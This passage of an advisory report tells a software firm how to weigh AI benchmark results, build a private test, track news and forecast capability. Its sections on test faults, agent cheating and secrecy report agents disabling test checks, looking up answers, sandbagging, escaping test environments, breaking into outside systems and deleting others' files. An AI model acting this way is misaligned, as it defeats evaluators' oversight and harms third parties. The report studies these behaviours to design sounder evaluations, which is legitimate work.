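A score's margin of error is also wider when the test's questions are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 when the questions were treated as independent, but about three times as large, 1.34, when the calculation allowed for the shared passages.

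Published error bars are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40–60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 3 points should be between 5 and 7.5.

### Faults that error bars miss

Error bars cover only chance. A score can also be wrong because of the test, the tester or the model's behaviour.

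| Fault | How it shows | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Performance drops on fresh or altered questions | Too high |
| Saturation | The leaders are only a few questions apart | Too low for the best models, so their lead looks too small |
| Wrong answer key | Strong models agree on an answer that the key rejects | Usually too low |
| Weak elicitation | Another tester gets much more from the same model, or many runs end in refusals or formatting errors | Too low |
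| Cheating | Transcripts contain a solution by a forbidden route | Too high |
| Test recognition | The model mentions a test, or behaves differently when the test is disguised | Behaviour looks too good, ability may look too low |
| Selective reporting | Expected tests, rivals or settings are missing | Too high |

Contamination is hard to prove from outside. Atlan, a data-software company, cites research in which reordering MMLU's answer options cut accuracy by up to 13%. Reordering shouldn't affect accuracy if a model can work out the answers. The model may have memorised the correct letters, but it may instead tend to pick certain positions whatever the question, so testing it on new questions is a better check.

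GPQA Diamond was saturated in April 2026. CodeSOTA, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists seven models that scored between 89% and 91.9%, a range of about six questions out of 198. Wang's rule treats a gap of less than about 4 points on a single run as a tie, so these scores can't be used to rank the seven models.

Wrong answer keys lower strong models' scores the most, since a weak model would have failed many of the faulty questions anyway. The first version of FrontierMath is an extreme case, with faults in 43% of its lower-tier problems. Difficulty estimates like NIST's can help find such questions. On GPQA Diamond, NIST found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty ratings and how hard the questions were for 22 models. Different questions may be hard for people and for models, or some of the ratings may be wrong.

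For weak elicitation, MiniMax's 23-point difference between two programming interfaces is still the clearest case.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every published number is correct. Meta's testing of 27 private variants on LMArena was one form, and choosing which benchmarks to report is another. If a supplier compares its model with an equally good rival on 20 independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of at least one significant win at the usual 5% level, which it could then put in a launch post. This is another reason for the unit to choose its tests before the launch.

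Test recognition matters most in tests of behaviour, where a model may follow the rules because it expects someone to check. It can also affect tests of ability if a model deliberately underperforms, which testers call sandbagging. Forkast describes a test of this kind that Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to game the test, it was completely wrong about which behaviour Apollo was measuring. Its strategy therefore didn't work, but the result still wasn't a clean measurement of normal behaviour. The International Network adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a transcript with no such remarks is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

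### When agents cheat

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the American centre's old transcripts for runs in which a model exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the testers had implemented it. In some runs the model looked up the answer, for example in a newer version of the code. In others it got around the scoring program, for example by disabling the checks in a test.

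Cheating produced at least 0.3% of the results on the security test Cybench and about the same share on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. The figure was at least 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, because some models crashed the server instead of exploiting the particular software flaw as required. Each of these runs counted as a success, so cheating raised the average CVE-Bench score by at least 4.8 percentage points. The effect on the coding score was negligible. The centre published these findings in late 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

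Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat on its cyber tasks. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is 2.7 points with a standard error of about 2.2, so it doesn't show that the newer model was less prone to cheating.

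AISI reviews transcripts by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating affected its published capability results. A score can therefore be sound even when models often try to cheat, provided the tester checks for cheating. Asking the model about its behavior isn't enough, because models said their own cheating was wrong less than half the time. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

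Buyers can now compare current models using the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, and its test items are private. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

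| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between Astra and the two Claude models could come from a single scenario, but the difference between Astra and Grok is too large for that. Tarnbrook should have a very good reason before letting a model near the bottom of the table work on hospital software. However, it can't use these rates to correct a benchmark score, because Gray Swan's scenarios differ from the benchmark's tasks.

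### Building a private test set

The best protection against most of these faults is a test made from Tarnbrook's own work that no developer has seen. The trial on 50 past repairs suggested earlier would be enough for a first look, but its standard error would be about 6 points, so choosing a supplier would take a larger sample of repairs.

#### Sampling

The number of tasks depends on the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose Tarnbrook would switch supplier only for a lead of 10 points, because switching is expensive. With Wang's approximation and scores near 73%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.197 / 0.10², or about 155 tasks. The firm could aim for 160 scored tasks and another 30 for practice. It needs few practice tasks because it wants to test products much as its engineers would use them, which leaves little to tune. The International Network would normally put most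 of the tasks in the practice group, but calls its percentages a rule of thumb.

The unit should list every repair from the past year and draw 240 at random, weighting the draw by how long each job took. Engineers asked to suggest tasks would probably remember the interesting ones. About 50 of the 240 may drop out because nobody can rebuild the old software or write a usable test. The unit should record how many do, since the results won't apply to work of that kind. It should also leave out repairs that an engineer made with the supplier's AI, because that AI may already have had access to the solution.

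Repairs to the same system resemble each other, like the questions about one passage in DROP. If results within a system have a correlation of 0.2, then 160 tasks from 40 systems, four from each, contain as much information as 160 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or 100 independent tasks. If they came from only 10 systems, they would be equivalent to only 40. Even with 40 systems and one attempt per task, the test could reliably detect only leads of about 12 points or more. Three attempts per task should lower that threshold somewhat, and adding more systems would help more than adding more repairs from the same ones.

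#### Scoring

Before any model is tested, the unit should check that each task's automatic tests fail the original faulty code and pass the engineer's repair. This catches wrong answer keys and impossible tasks. Impossible tasks can also be dangerous. When AISI accidentally set one, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system, and set off a security alert.

The model should see some of the automatic tests, as an engineer would, but not all of them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that 33% of agents cheated in the first round when told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Hidden tests that check other values will catch many repairs that only produce the expected output. Vaid also found that 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, so each attempt should start in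 a clean environment with no record of earlier attempts.

Most of the other rules come from NIST's advice on cheating. The agent's tools should have no internet access, the project's history must not contain the later fix, and the instructions should state exactly what the model may not do. An AI reviewer can compare each successful run with the engineer's solution and flag unusual ones for a person to read. The unit should also read about 40 transcripts per model, chosen at random from both passes and failures, to find out what the reviewer misses.

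When maintenance work has no automatic test, two engineers can grade the results against a written rubric without knowing which model produced them. The unit should report these grades separately.

#### Secrecy

Tarnbrook can't test a commercial model without sending it the tasks, so the contract should forbid the supplier from keeping them or training on them. The hidden tests and solutions should never leave Tarnbrook's own systems, and the agent should have no access to the machine that stores them. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. Tarnbrook also has to remove client data and passwords from the code before the first run.

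NIST's testing programme with secret datasets may later offer another way to test models on private tasks. MeriTalk reports that data owners can submit a dataset and receive leading models' results on it. Tarnbrook would have to wait until the programme covers software, and would need its clients' permission to submit their code.

#### Reruns and cost

At each major release, the unit should run the new model and the current one on the same tasks, with the same software. Rerunning the current model shows whether the setup has changed. If its score has changed by more than the usual variation between runs, the unit should look for a new default setting or a fault at the hosting company before comparing the two models. A short run on the practice tasks will reveal most such problems.

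The unit should leave the temperature at the product's normal setting. Miller shows that reducing it to zero to remove noise can turn differences between attempts into larger differences between tasks, which repeated attempts can't average away.

With 160 tasks, three attempts per task and two models, each rerun takes 960 runs. At $3 per run, the model fees come to $2,880. Reading 80 transcripts for 15 minutes each takes 20 hours, or $1,200 at $60 an hour. Six reruns a year would cost about $24,500. Preparing the 240 candidate tasks might take an hour each, adding a one-time cost of $14,400. The total is modest for evidence that bears on a plan to hire 60 engineers.

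#### When to retire it

Tarnbrook should replace about a quarter of the tasks each year with recent repairs. This keeps the test close to current work, and the remaining tasks allow old results to be compared with new ones. A model that does much better on old tasks than on new ones may have seen the old ones. But with 120 old tasks and 40 new ones, the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, so only a gap of more than 16 points would be clear evidence of this.

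The unit should retire the whole set when someone outside the firm has published it, or when the best models fail fewer than about 16 of the 160 tasks. With so few failures, many may be due to faulty tasks, and the unit should build a harder set from longer repairs. It should run both sets on the same two or three models before dropping the old one.

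## Running the weekly, monthly and quarterly routine

Tarnbrook can rerun its private test only a few times a year, but news about AI arrives daily. The routine below is a proposal for one analyst working about one day a week and an experienced engineer who reviews the work for an hour. They should correct its time estimates after the first quarter.

The routine borrows two practices from intelligence work. Military analysts who use the Admiralty code grade a source with a letter and its information with a number, because a reliable source can pass on a doubtful claim. Intelligence analysts also list in advance the events that would show a threat is growing, and Tarnbrook's triggers serve the same purpose.

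### One analyst's week

The monitoring week runs from Monday to Sunday, and the analyst does most of the work on the following Monday.

| Step | Minutes | Finished when |
|---|---|---|
| Look through alerts, ten minutes each working day | 50 | No urgent item is waiting |
| Collect the week's items from feeds | 40 | Each has a link and a date |
| Remove duplicates | 30 | There is one line per result |
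| Trace each result to its primary page | 60 | The analyst has opened the page of whoever ran the test |
| Enter it in the claim log and grade it | 100 | Every field has a value or "not stated" |
| Compare it with the triggers | 20 | Each trigger is met, not met or undecided |
| Write one page | 60 | The reviewer has approved it |
| Do one monthly or quarterly job | 120 | The calendar entry is ticked off |

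These add up to eight hours, which is enough time for about ten results a week. When collecting results, the analyst should therefore drop any that don't bear on at least one of the three decisions.

The feeds are newsletters, page-change alerts and searches. Searches should use words from titles as well as document numbers. NIST numbered several earlier guides in its "AI 800" series, but the November draft on uplift is SP 2400-801, so a search for "AI 800" would miss it.

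Headlines are a poor way to spot duplicates. TechRadar gave three different headlines to one article about OpenAI's figures on AI in its own research, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Two different posts can also look like one. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* on 6 September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which has new data, on 18 November 2026. The analyst should group items by who produced the data and when they first published it.

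Tracing a result means following links back to whoever measured it, which matters because details change along the way. TechRadar described researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day" on coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), $23,000 was the 90th percentile in October, so about one researcher in ten used more. The figure also valued usage at list prices, which OpenAI did not necessarily pay. If the analyst can't reach the primary page within 15 minutes, they mark the row "primary not opened" and give it low confidence.

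The reviewer shouldn't be the manager who wants to hire 60 engineers. The reviewer picks three rows at random, opens the primary pages and copies out the figures without looking at the analyst's. If the reviewer and analyst disagree, the row keeps the lower of their two confidence ratings until they settle it.

The private test doesn't fit into this day. Reading the transcripts takes 20 hours per rerun, so the maintenance group has to lend someone to do it.

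### The claim log

A spreadsheet with one row for each result is enough. The analyst adds dated amendments and never overwrites a row, so anyone can later see what the firm knew when it made a decision.

High confidence requires a publicly accessible primary source, stated test conditions, and either a second independent measurement or a result that anyone can check. A well-described result that only one party has measured gets medium confidence, and everything else gets low confidence.

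The two example rows come from the week of 16 November 2026. Here they run downwards to fit the page.

| Field | METR's capability update | OpenAI's research data |
|---|---|---|
| Result | GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. Horizons double every 3.6 months | Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, and 23% in March |
| Who measured it | METR, independent | OpenAI, on its own staff's work |
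| First public | 20 November | 18 November |
| Logged | 23 November | 23 November |
| Model and first purchase date | GPT-6 Astra, on sale by September | Agents used inside OpenAI, no purchase date |
| Version and conditions | TH2, with mostly estimated human times | Revised method, with estimated human times and success rates |
| Known weaknesses | Few measured times for long tasks | Staff may have changed which tasks they delegate |
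| Confidence | Medium | Medium for the October level, low for the rise as a sign of better models |
| Decision | Staffing | Staffing |
| Trigger | Undecided | None depends on a lab's own data |
| Copies seen | 6 pages | 4 pages |
| Amendments | 30 November: level uncertain by a factor of 2.3 either way, trigger not met | None |

The METR amendment comes from ErnestScribbler, whose reanalysis appeared six days after the row was first due. The doubling time in the row can stay.

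The OpenAI row needs two grades because it contains two claims. OpenAI can count what its agents finished in October, but if researchers now delegate easier tasks, the success rate could double without the models improving.

When some of the evidence for a result is hidden, the weaknesses field should list what is hidden. METR's November assessment of Anthropic makes this easy because it includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is another reason to keep that estimate at medium.

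### A calendar for the sources

| Source | How often it publishes | Typical lag | Access | Slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sites and newsletters | Daily | Hours to days | Mostly free | Weekly, as leads |
| Labs' launch posts and system cards | With each release | None, but amendments follow for weeks | Free | Weekly, and again after a month |
| AISI's blog | About weekly, with long quiet spells | From under a month to over two months after a release | Free | Weekly |
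| NIST's list of CAISSI news | Irregularly | About a month for recent Chinese models | Free | Weekly |
| METR's time horizons | Irregularly | None to 77 days, once over six months | Free, with raw data | Monthly, plus an alert |
| Epoch AI's ECI | Whenever new results arrive | Varies, so record it | Free download | Monthly |
| Artificial Analysis | Continually, with nine index versions in 2026 | Varies, so record it | Scores free, full reports paid | Monthly |
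| Gray Swan's cheating tracker | New in December 2026 | Not yet known | Free | Monthly |
| Labs' reports on their own research and risks | Every few months | About a month for OpenAI's October data | Free, partly redacted | Monthly |
| Model prices | Any day | None | Free | Monthly |
| Epoch AI's chip and data-centre series | Monthly to quarterly | About a month after a quarter ends for chips | Free download | Quarterly |
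| METR's progress reports and risk reviews | A few times a year | Weeks to months | Free | Quarterly |
| The International Network and Japan's institute | A few times a year | About six weeks behind CAISSI in one case | Free, some only in Japanese | Quarterly |

The two hours a week for slower jobs come to 26 hours a quarter. Three monthly rounds of four hours use 12 of them and the quarterly round perhaps ten, which leaves four for fixing whatever breaks. The monthly round is mostly downloading dated files. The analyst also uses the quarterly round to revisit old rows, look for withdrawn or corrected results, and ask each decision owner whether the question still matters.

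The lag column is the one that needs regular correction. OpenAI's first two research posts were published 73 days apart, but EconoTimes reports that the company gave no date for a third. The analyst should expect it early in 2027 and draw no conclusions if it is late.

AISI's blog index shows no date beside some posts, so the analyst should take the date from the post itself. One of these undated listings is among AISI's most important posts of the year, an incident report on agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The analyst should also put fixed dates on the calendar, such as 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, and the contract renewal in June.

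### Triggers and the people who act on them

A trigger obliges somebody to review a decision. It doesn't settle what they should decide.

| Decision | Trigger | Evidence required | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring 60 junior engineers | A model on sale has an 80% horizon above 4 hours even at the low end of its range, and finishes 80% of Tarnbrook's own hour-long repairs | METR's figure and the private test | Head of maintenance, within 30 days |
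| The 30-day patching window | A downloadable model turns published fixes for widely used software into working exploits for under $5,000 each | One credible first-hand report | Head of security, within five working days |
| Renewing the supplier's contract | A rival leads by at least 10 points on the private test, outside the margin of error, at no higher cost per finished repair | The private test | Head of purchasing, by the end of April |

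The 4-hour limit should change if the timing trial with new hires gives a ratio other than four.

The evidence required differs because mistakes have different consequences. An unnecessary review of the patching window wastes a few hours, while waiting for a second report could leave hospital servers open to attack. Cancelling 60 jobs because of one chart would be much harder to undo.

October's Firefox experiment with GLM 5.3, which cost roughly $1,000 per exploit, already meets the security trigger. Once the head of security has reviewed the window, that trigger will no longer be useful because it will stay met. The next trigger could be the same result on the operating system or database that Tarnbrook's servers run.

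When choosing a supplier, Tarnbrook uses public indexes only to decide which models to try. If a rival model leads on the Coding Agent Index by more than the noise, the maintenance group runs it on the private tasks. Purchasing hears about it only if it also does better on those tasks.

#### Keeping calm at a release

Anthropic and OpenAI alone had at least five launches between 1 September and 17 November 2026. A special memo for each would mean one about every two weeks, and managers would soon stop reading them.

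The analyst can avoid this by writing down the expected result before looking at the scores. The leading ECI scores have risen by about 14 points a year, so a new leader three months after the last one should score about 3.5 points higher. A gain of 3 or 4 points is ordinary progress and needs only one line in the weekly note. A gain of 10 is worth investigating, first by checking whether the index itself has changed.

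Triggers also need maintenance. If a trigger fires twice in a year and the owner leaves the decision unchanged both times, the trigger is too sensitive or the decision doesn't depend on AI. If the owner changes the decision without the trigger having fired, the unit was watching the wrong thing.

#### What can't wait until Monday

Some news should reach a decision owner the same day:

- a first-hand report of a new attack on software that Tarnbrook runs, or of a downloadable model that makes such attacks much cheaper
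- a security incident, withdrawal or sudden change of terms at Tarnbrook's supplier
- a warning from a lab that a coming model may have critical cyber capabilities, such as OpenAI's notice about Astra on 7 August
- evidence that a model Tarnbrook's engineers already use has tampered with code or escaped its test environment.

The note should have five lines: what happened, who reported it, whether the analyst has opened the primary source, what the owner should check, and when the next update will come. A record score, a famous theorem or a lab's forecast can wait, even if many people are forwarding the story.

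An event may be urgent for only some customers. In October AISI examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. A firm whose engineers use Anthropic's models should have heard about this the same day, but a firm that buys its models elsewhere could have waited until Monday.

### The week of 16 to 22 November 2026

The busy week began on Tuesday, when OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models. On Wednesday it published its research data, and METR's capability update followed on Friday. This is how the analyst might have sorted the material:

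| Item | Date | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 models | 17 November | Logged | New candidates for the private test |
| OpenAI's research data | 18 November | Logged | First figures for October |
| OpenAI's post on managing frontier risk | By 19 November | Logged without a score | Describes safeguards, for the supplier file |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | 18 November | Held | Allegations, complaint not yet read |
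| METR's capability update | 20 November | Logged, trigger undecided | 80% horizon and its range still to copy |
| Naam's critique of METR's chart | 21 November | Attached to both rows | Reuses other people's data |
| Epoch AI's test of models on its own work | No date shown | Held | Date and scoring to check |
| OpenAI's figure of 0.732 | 22 November | Held, added a week late | Nobody can compare it yet |

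The log entry for OpenAI's risk post came from Techkoll's *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026), a Swedish summary that links to both of Wednesday's posts. EconoTimes also ran a story on Wednesday about OpenAI tightening its safeguards. That story may well describe the same post, so the analyst should compare the two before giving the story a separate row.

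The lawsuit concerns at least 80 incidents in which California's attorney general says OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments. If OpenAI were Tarnbrook's supplier, the analyst would have needed to send purchasing a note the same day. Either way, the analyst leaves the count out of the log's results until after reading how the state defines an incident.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from real work inside OpenAI and Google contradicts forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam's ratios are his own calculations, not new measurements, but they draw on Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which may contain first-hand data on Tarnbrook's staffing question. An analyst who had missed the card should read it and add a row for it.

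*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. That could matter more for staffing than a one-point gain on an index, so it is worth spending half an hour checking it the following week.

The last item shows why the log needs two dates. On Sunday OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed that an unreleased model had lowered a key pretraining measure to 0.732. The Taiwanese news report *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (自由時報, 2026) appeared on Wednesday, too late for Monday's note. The number means little until someone establishes what it measures, on which text, and what OpenAI's public models score. Pachocki also warned that AI could greatly speed up development of its successors as early as 2027. The analyst should file this forecast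 separately so that someone can score it later.

Monday's page might then have read:

> **AI monitoring, 16–22 November 2026**
>
> METR's new chart puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at about 40 hours, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. For staffing, we roughly estimate its 80% horizon at 7 hours, against our limit of 4, but we don't have a range yet, so the trigger is undecided. OpenAI says its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, which is less impressive than METR's chart might suggest. We ask the head of maintenance to start the timing trial with new hires in December. The patching review prompted by October's Firefox result is still open, and we ask the head of security for a finishing date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on Tuesday, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Launch-day scores give us no reason to change supplier, and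 we will add both models to the list for our own test. We are holding three items for checking: METR's 80% figure and range, the California lawsuit against OpenAI, and Epoch AI's test on real work, which seems to show weaker results than the benchmarks. We have medium confidence in METR's results and OpenAI's October level, and low confidence in any conclusion about how fast OpenAI's agents are improving.

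A week later, the reanalysis of METR's method put the low end of the 7-hour estimate at about 3 hours, so the analyst could mark the trigger "not met". The low end has to rise by only about a third to meet it, which would take roughly six weeks at the current growth rate in METR's estimates, so the head of maintenance should expect a review early in 2027.

### Where the routine goes wrong

#### One result, many pages

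The OpenAI and METR publications had led to at least ten more pages by Sunday, but there were still only two measurements, and they were of different things. An analyst counting pages might have wrongly thought a dozen sources agreed.

Newsroom America's story on METR is the clearest case. It cites two articles, both summaries of a single MIT Technology Review piece that was itself reporting on METR. For OpenAI's data, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) led with the 46% on Friday, and TechRadar led with the 79% on Saturday. Both figures come from the same post, and the 79% is how often agents succeeded at monitoring training runs. The "copies seen" field records the repeated coverage without raising the confidence grade.

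#### Watching only the winners

If the analyst logs only the top model on each index, the log will overstate progress, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually inflated by chance. It will also omit the cheaper models that Tarnbrook might use. Publishers drop weak models too. When METR moved to version 1.1, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some had been far from the frontier when they came out.

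A fixed watch list helps. The unit could follow eight models for a year whatever their rank, including the one Tarnbrook's engineers use, a cheap one, two open-weight ones and last year's leader. The list also has rows for failures and missing scores.

#### Indexes that change under the same name

Epoch AI calculated the ECI from 41 benchmarks in June 2026 and from 59 by December. The name didn't change, so somebody who copied one number each quarter wouldn't have noticed. OpenAI also revised its method, so the analyst should take both the March and October figures from the November post instead of joining them to September's.

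At each download, the analyst checks the scores of the same three old models, chosen because nobody is still changing them. If all three scores have moved, the index itself has changed. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are unsuitable for checking the ECI because Epoch AI fixes their values.

#### Summaries in place of sources

An AI tool can save perhaps an hour by collecting the week's items, translating them and suggesting which ones belong together, but entering its summary in the log causes problems. For example, Techkoll's article, which an AI wrote and a person reviewed, is a good lead because it links to OpenAI's posts and labels the figures as the company's own. But it reports no success rates, so nobody could fill in a log row from it.

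Human summaries need the same caution. Faisal wrote that no model "cleared the bar" on judgment-heavy work, while Newsroom America reported that METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. The two articles may be describing different tasks or standards. The conflict would be lost in a summary of only one article, and a person summarizing both might guess at how to resolve it. Checking METR's report is quicker than debating the two accounts.

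### With a larger team

A second person should do the reviewer's job properly before anyone adds sources. With two or three people, one can collect and trace while another grades without having seen the headlines. Each of the three decisions can also have its own specialist. The team could also take over the private test, the only evidence here that Tarnbrook's competitors can't read, and hire a Chinese or Japanese speaker for the open-weight models.

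The note should stay at one page even though a bigger team will find more to report, because the head of security will still have only ten minutes to read it on Monday afternoon.

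## Extrapolating a trend and scoring the forecast

The claim log records what models can do now. The 60 junior engineers would start next summer and stay for years, so the staffing plan also needs an estimate of what models will be able to do during that time. The usual method is to fit a line to past results and extend it. Most of the error comes from the choice of scale, starting level and period.

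### Projecting METR's time horizon

The unit should pick the scale on which past results fall closest to a straight line, then test that choice by using earlier results to predict later ones it already has. On METR's version 1.1, GPT-5 (August 2025) had a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) about 12. A straight line in hours adds 1.4 hours a month and gives 22 hours for September 2026. A straight line in the logarithm of hours multiplies the horizon by 3.4 every six months and gives 49 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, so the logarithmic forecast was closer. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and METR changed its tasks before it tested Astra, but the same check works on a longer series. For a benchmark scored in per cent, either line would eventually pass 100%, so it's better to extend the ECI.

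With more data, the analyst can fit the line by regression, plotting the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date. A common mistake is to use the date the result was published instead. Astra's system card came out on 3 September and METR's result on 20 November, so a line that starts in November makes every forecast eleven weeks late.

If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every *d* months, it is 40 × 2^(t/d) hours after *t* months. The table compares the rate that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November with METR's original rate.

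| | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings in 12 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Horizon in September 2027 | About 400 hours | About 130 hours |
| The same, if the true starting level is 17 hours | 175 hours | 57 hours |
| The same, if the true starting level is 92 hours | 930 hours | 300 hours |
| Shift in every date from that error | 4.3 months | 8.4 months |

The 17 and 92 hours apply ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, and 1.2 × 3.6 months is 4.3 months.

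An error in the starting level shifts every forecast date by the same amount, while the effect of an error in the growth rate increases with time. After about nine months, the choice between the two rates matters more than a 2.3-fold error in the level. After two years, the faster rate gives over 4,000 hours and the slower one about 430.

A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* put Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours on a set of machine-learning problems, three times METR's figure, and estimated a doubling time of 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). For large software jobs that are easy to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon of public models in March 2026 at between a month and several years.

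The 80% horizon, which Tarnbrook's trigger uses, is less certain still. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR overstates it about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones pull the success rate down. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, its method gave about 5 minutes and METR's gave 42. In the comments, someone from METR replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation, and a statistician who works with METR reported getting about twice METR's figures for recent models. The post's author then withdrew part of the description of METR's method. Separately, METR estimated in March that its 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% higher. Estimates from largely the same data range from about an eighth of METR's figure to double it, so Tarnbrook has good reason to take the level from its private test and only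 the growth rate from METR.

Until that test exists, Tarnbrook has to rely on a rough projection. Suppose it wants to know when a model on sale will be able to complete, with 80% reliability, a repair that takes a Tarnbrook engineer a full day. Assuming newcomers take four times as long as experienced staff, that repair is 32 hours on METR's scale, compared with roughly 7 for Astra. The projected date is May 2027 at the faster rate and December 2027 at the slower one. Including the 2.3-fold error, the range runs from December 2026 to August 2028. That range is too wide to tell whether next summer's recruits will still have day-long repairs to do in their first year, which is a reason to hire 30 in 2027 and decide about the other 30 later.

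Before relying on the faster, 3.6-month rate, the unit should write down what would prove it wrong. For a leading model released at the start of June 2027, the faster rate gives about 226 hours and the slower rate about 98. The unit could agree to drop the faster rate if no model on sale by then measures above 150 hours on METR's TH2 tasks. Using the same tasks for both measurements removes much of the error in the level. The upper end of one model's interval can still be 12 times the lower end, so the unit should look at all the models METR has added since November. It should restart the forecast if METR replaces the tasks.

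### Which years to fit

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the data up to a cut-off date, ranging from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. It then compared each curve's predictions with later results, mainly from the next six months. It repeated the test with successively later cut-offs.

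Progress had sped up on the first three measures. Two separate lines predicted these measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so the evidence supports an acceleration around 2024 but doesn't establish the current growth rate.

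WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs haven't concentrated on training models for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Epoch AI also cautions that the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

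If reasoning models are on a new trend, a fit that goes back to 2019 mixes two trends and will forecast too little growth. A fit that starts in 2023 includes the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons grew too easily. Starting in 2024 avoids most of this range but leaves fewer models to fit. The recent rate may also be temporary, since labs were expanding reinforcement learning from a small base and can't keep multiplying it once it uses much of their computing power. METR's November figures don't show such a slowdown yet. Tarnbrook should use the recent rate for its main forecast and keep a seven-month doubling time as the slow case.

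Even with the years settled, the data allow several shapes. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four kinds of curve to version 1.1 and found that they matched past results about equally well:

| Curve, on the logarithmic scale | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
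| Quadratic, with accelerating growth | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic fits differ by ten months on the nearer milestone and by two and a half years on the farther one. This widening gap is a reason to extend a benchmark trend by no more than about a year, even though the dates predate Astra and are already old.

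### Whether capability has equal units

A claim that AI has "accelerated" assumes that each point on the scale represents the same amount of improvement. Gregory Lewis, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but that doesn't make the first 50% better. The score has to represent skill at the test's questions, and that skill has to represent what we care about. If either connection is imprecise, the scores still rank the pupils in the right order, but they don't show how much better one is than the other.

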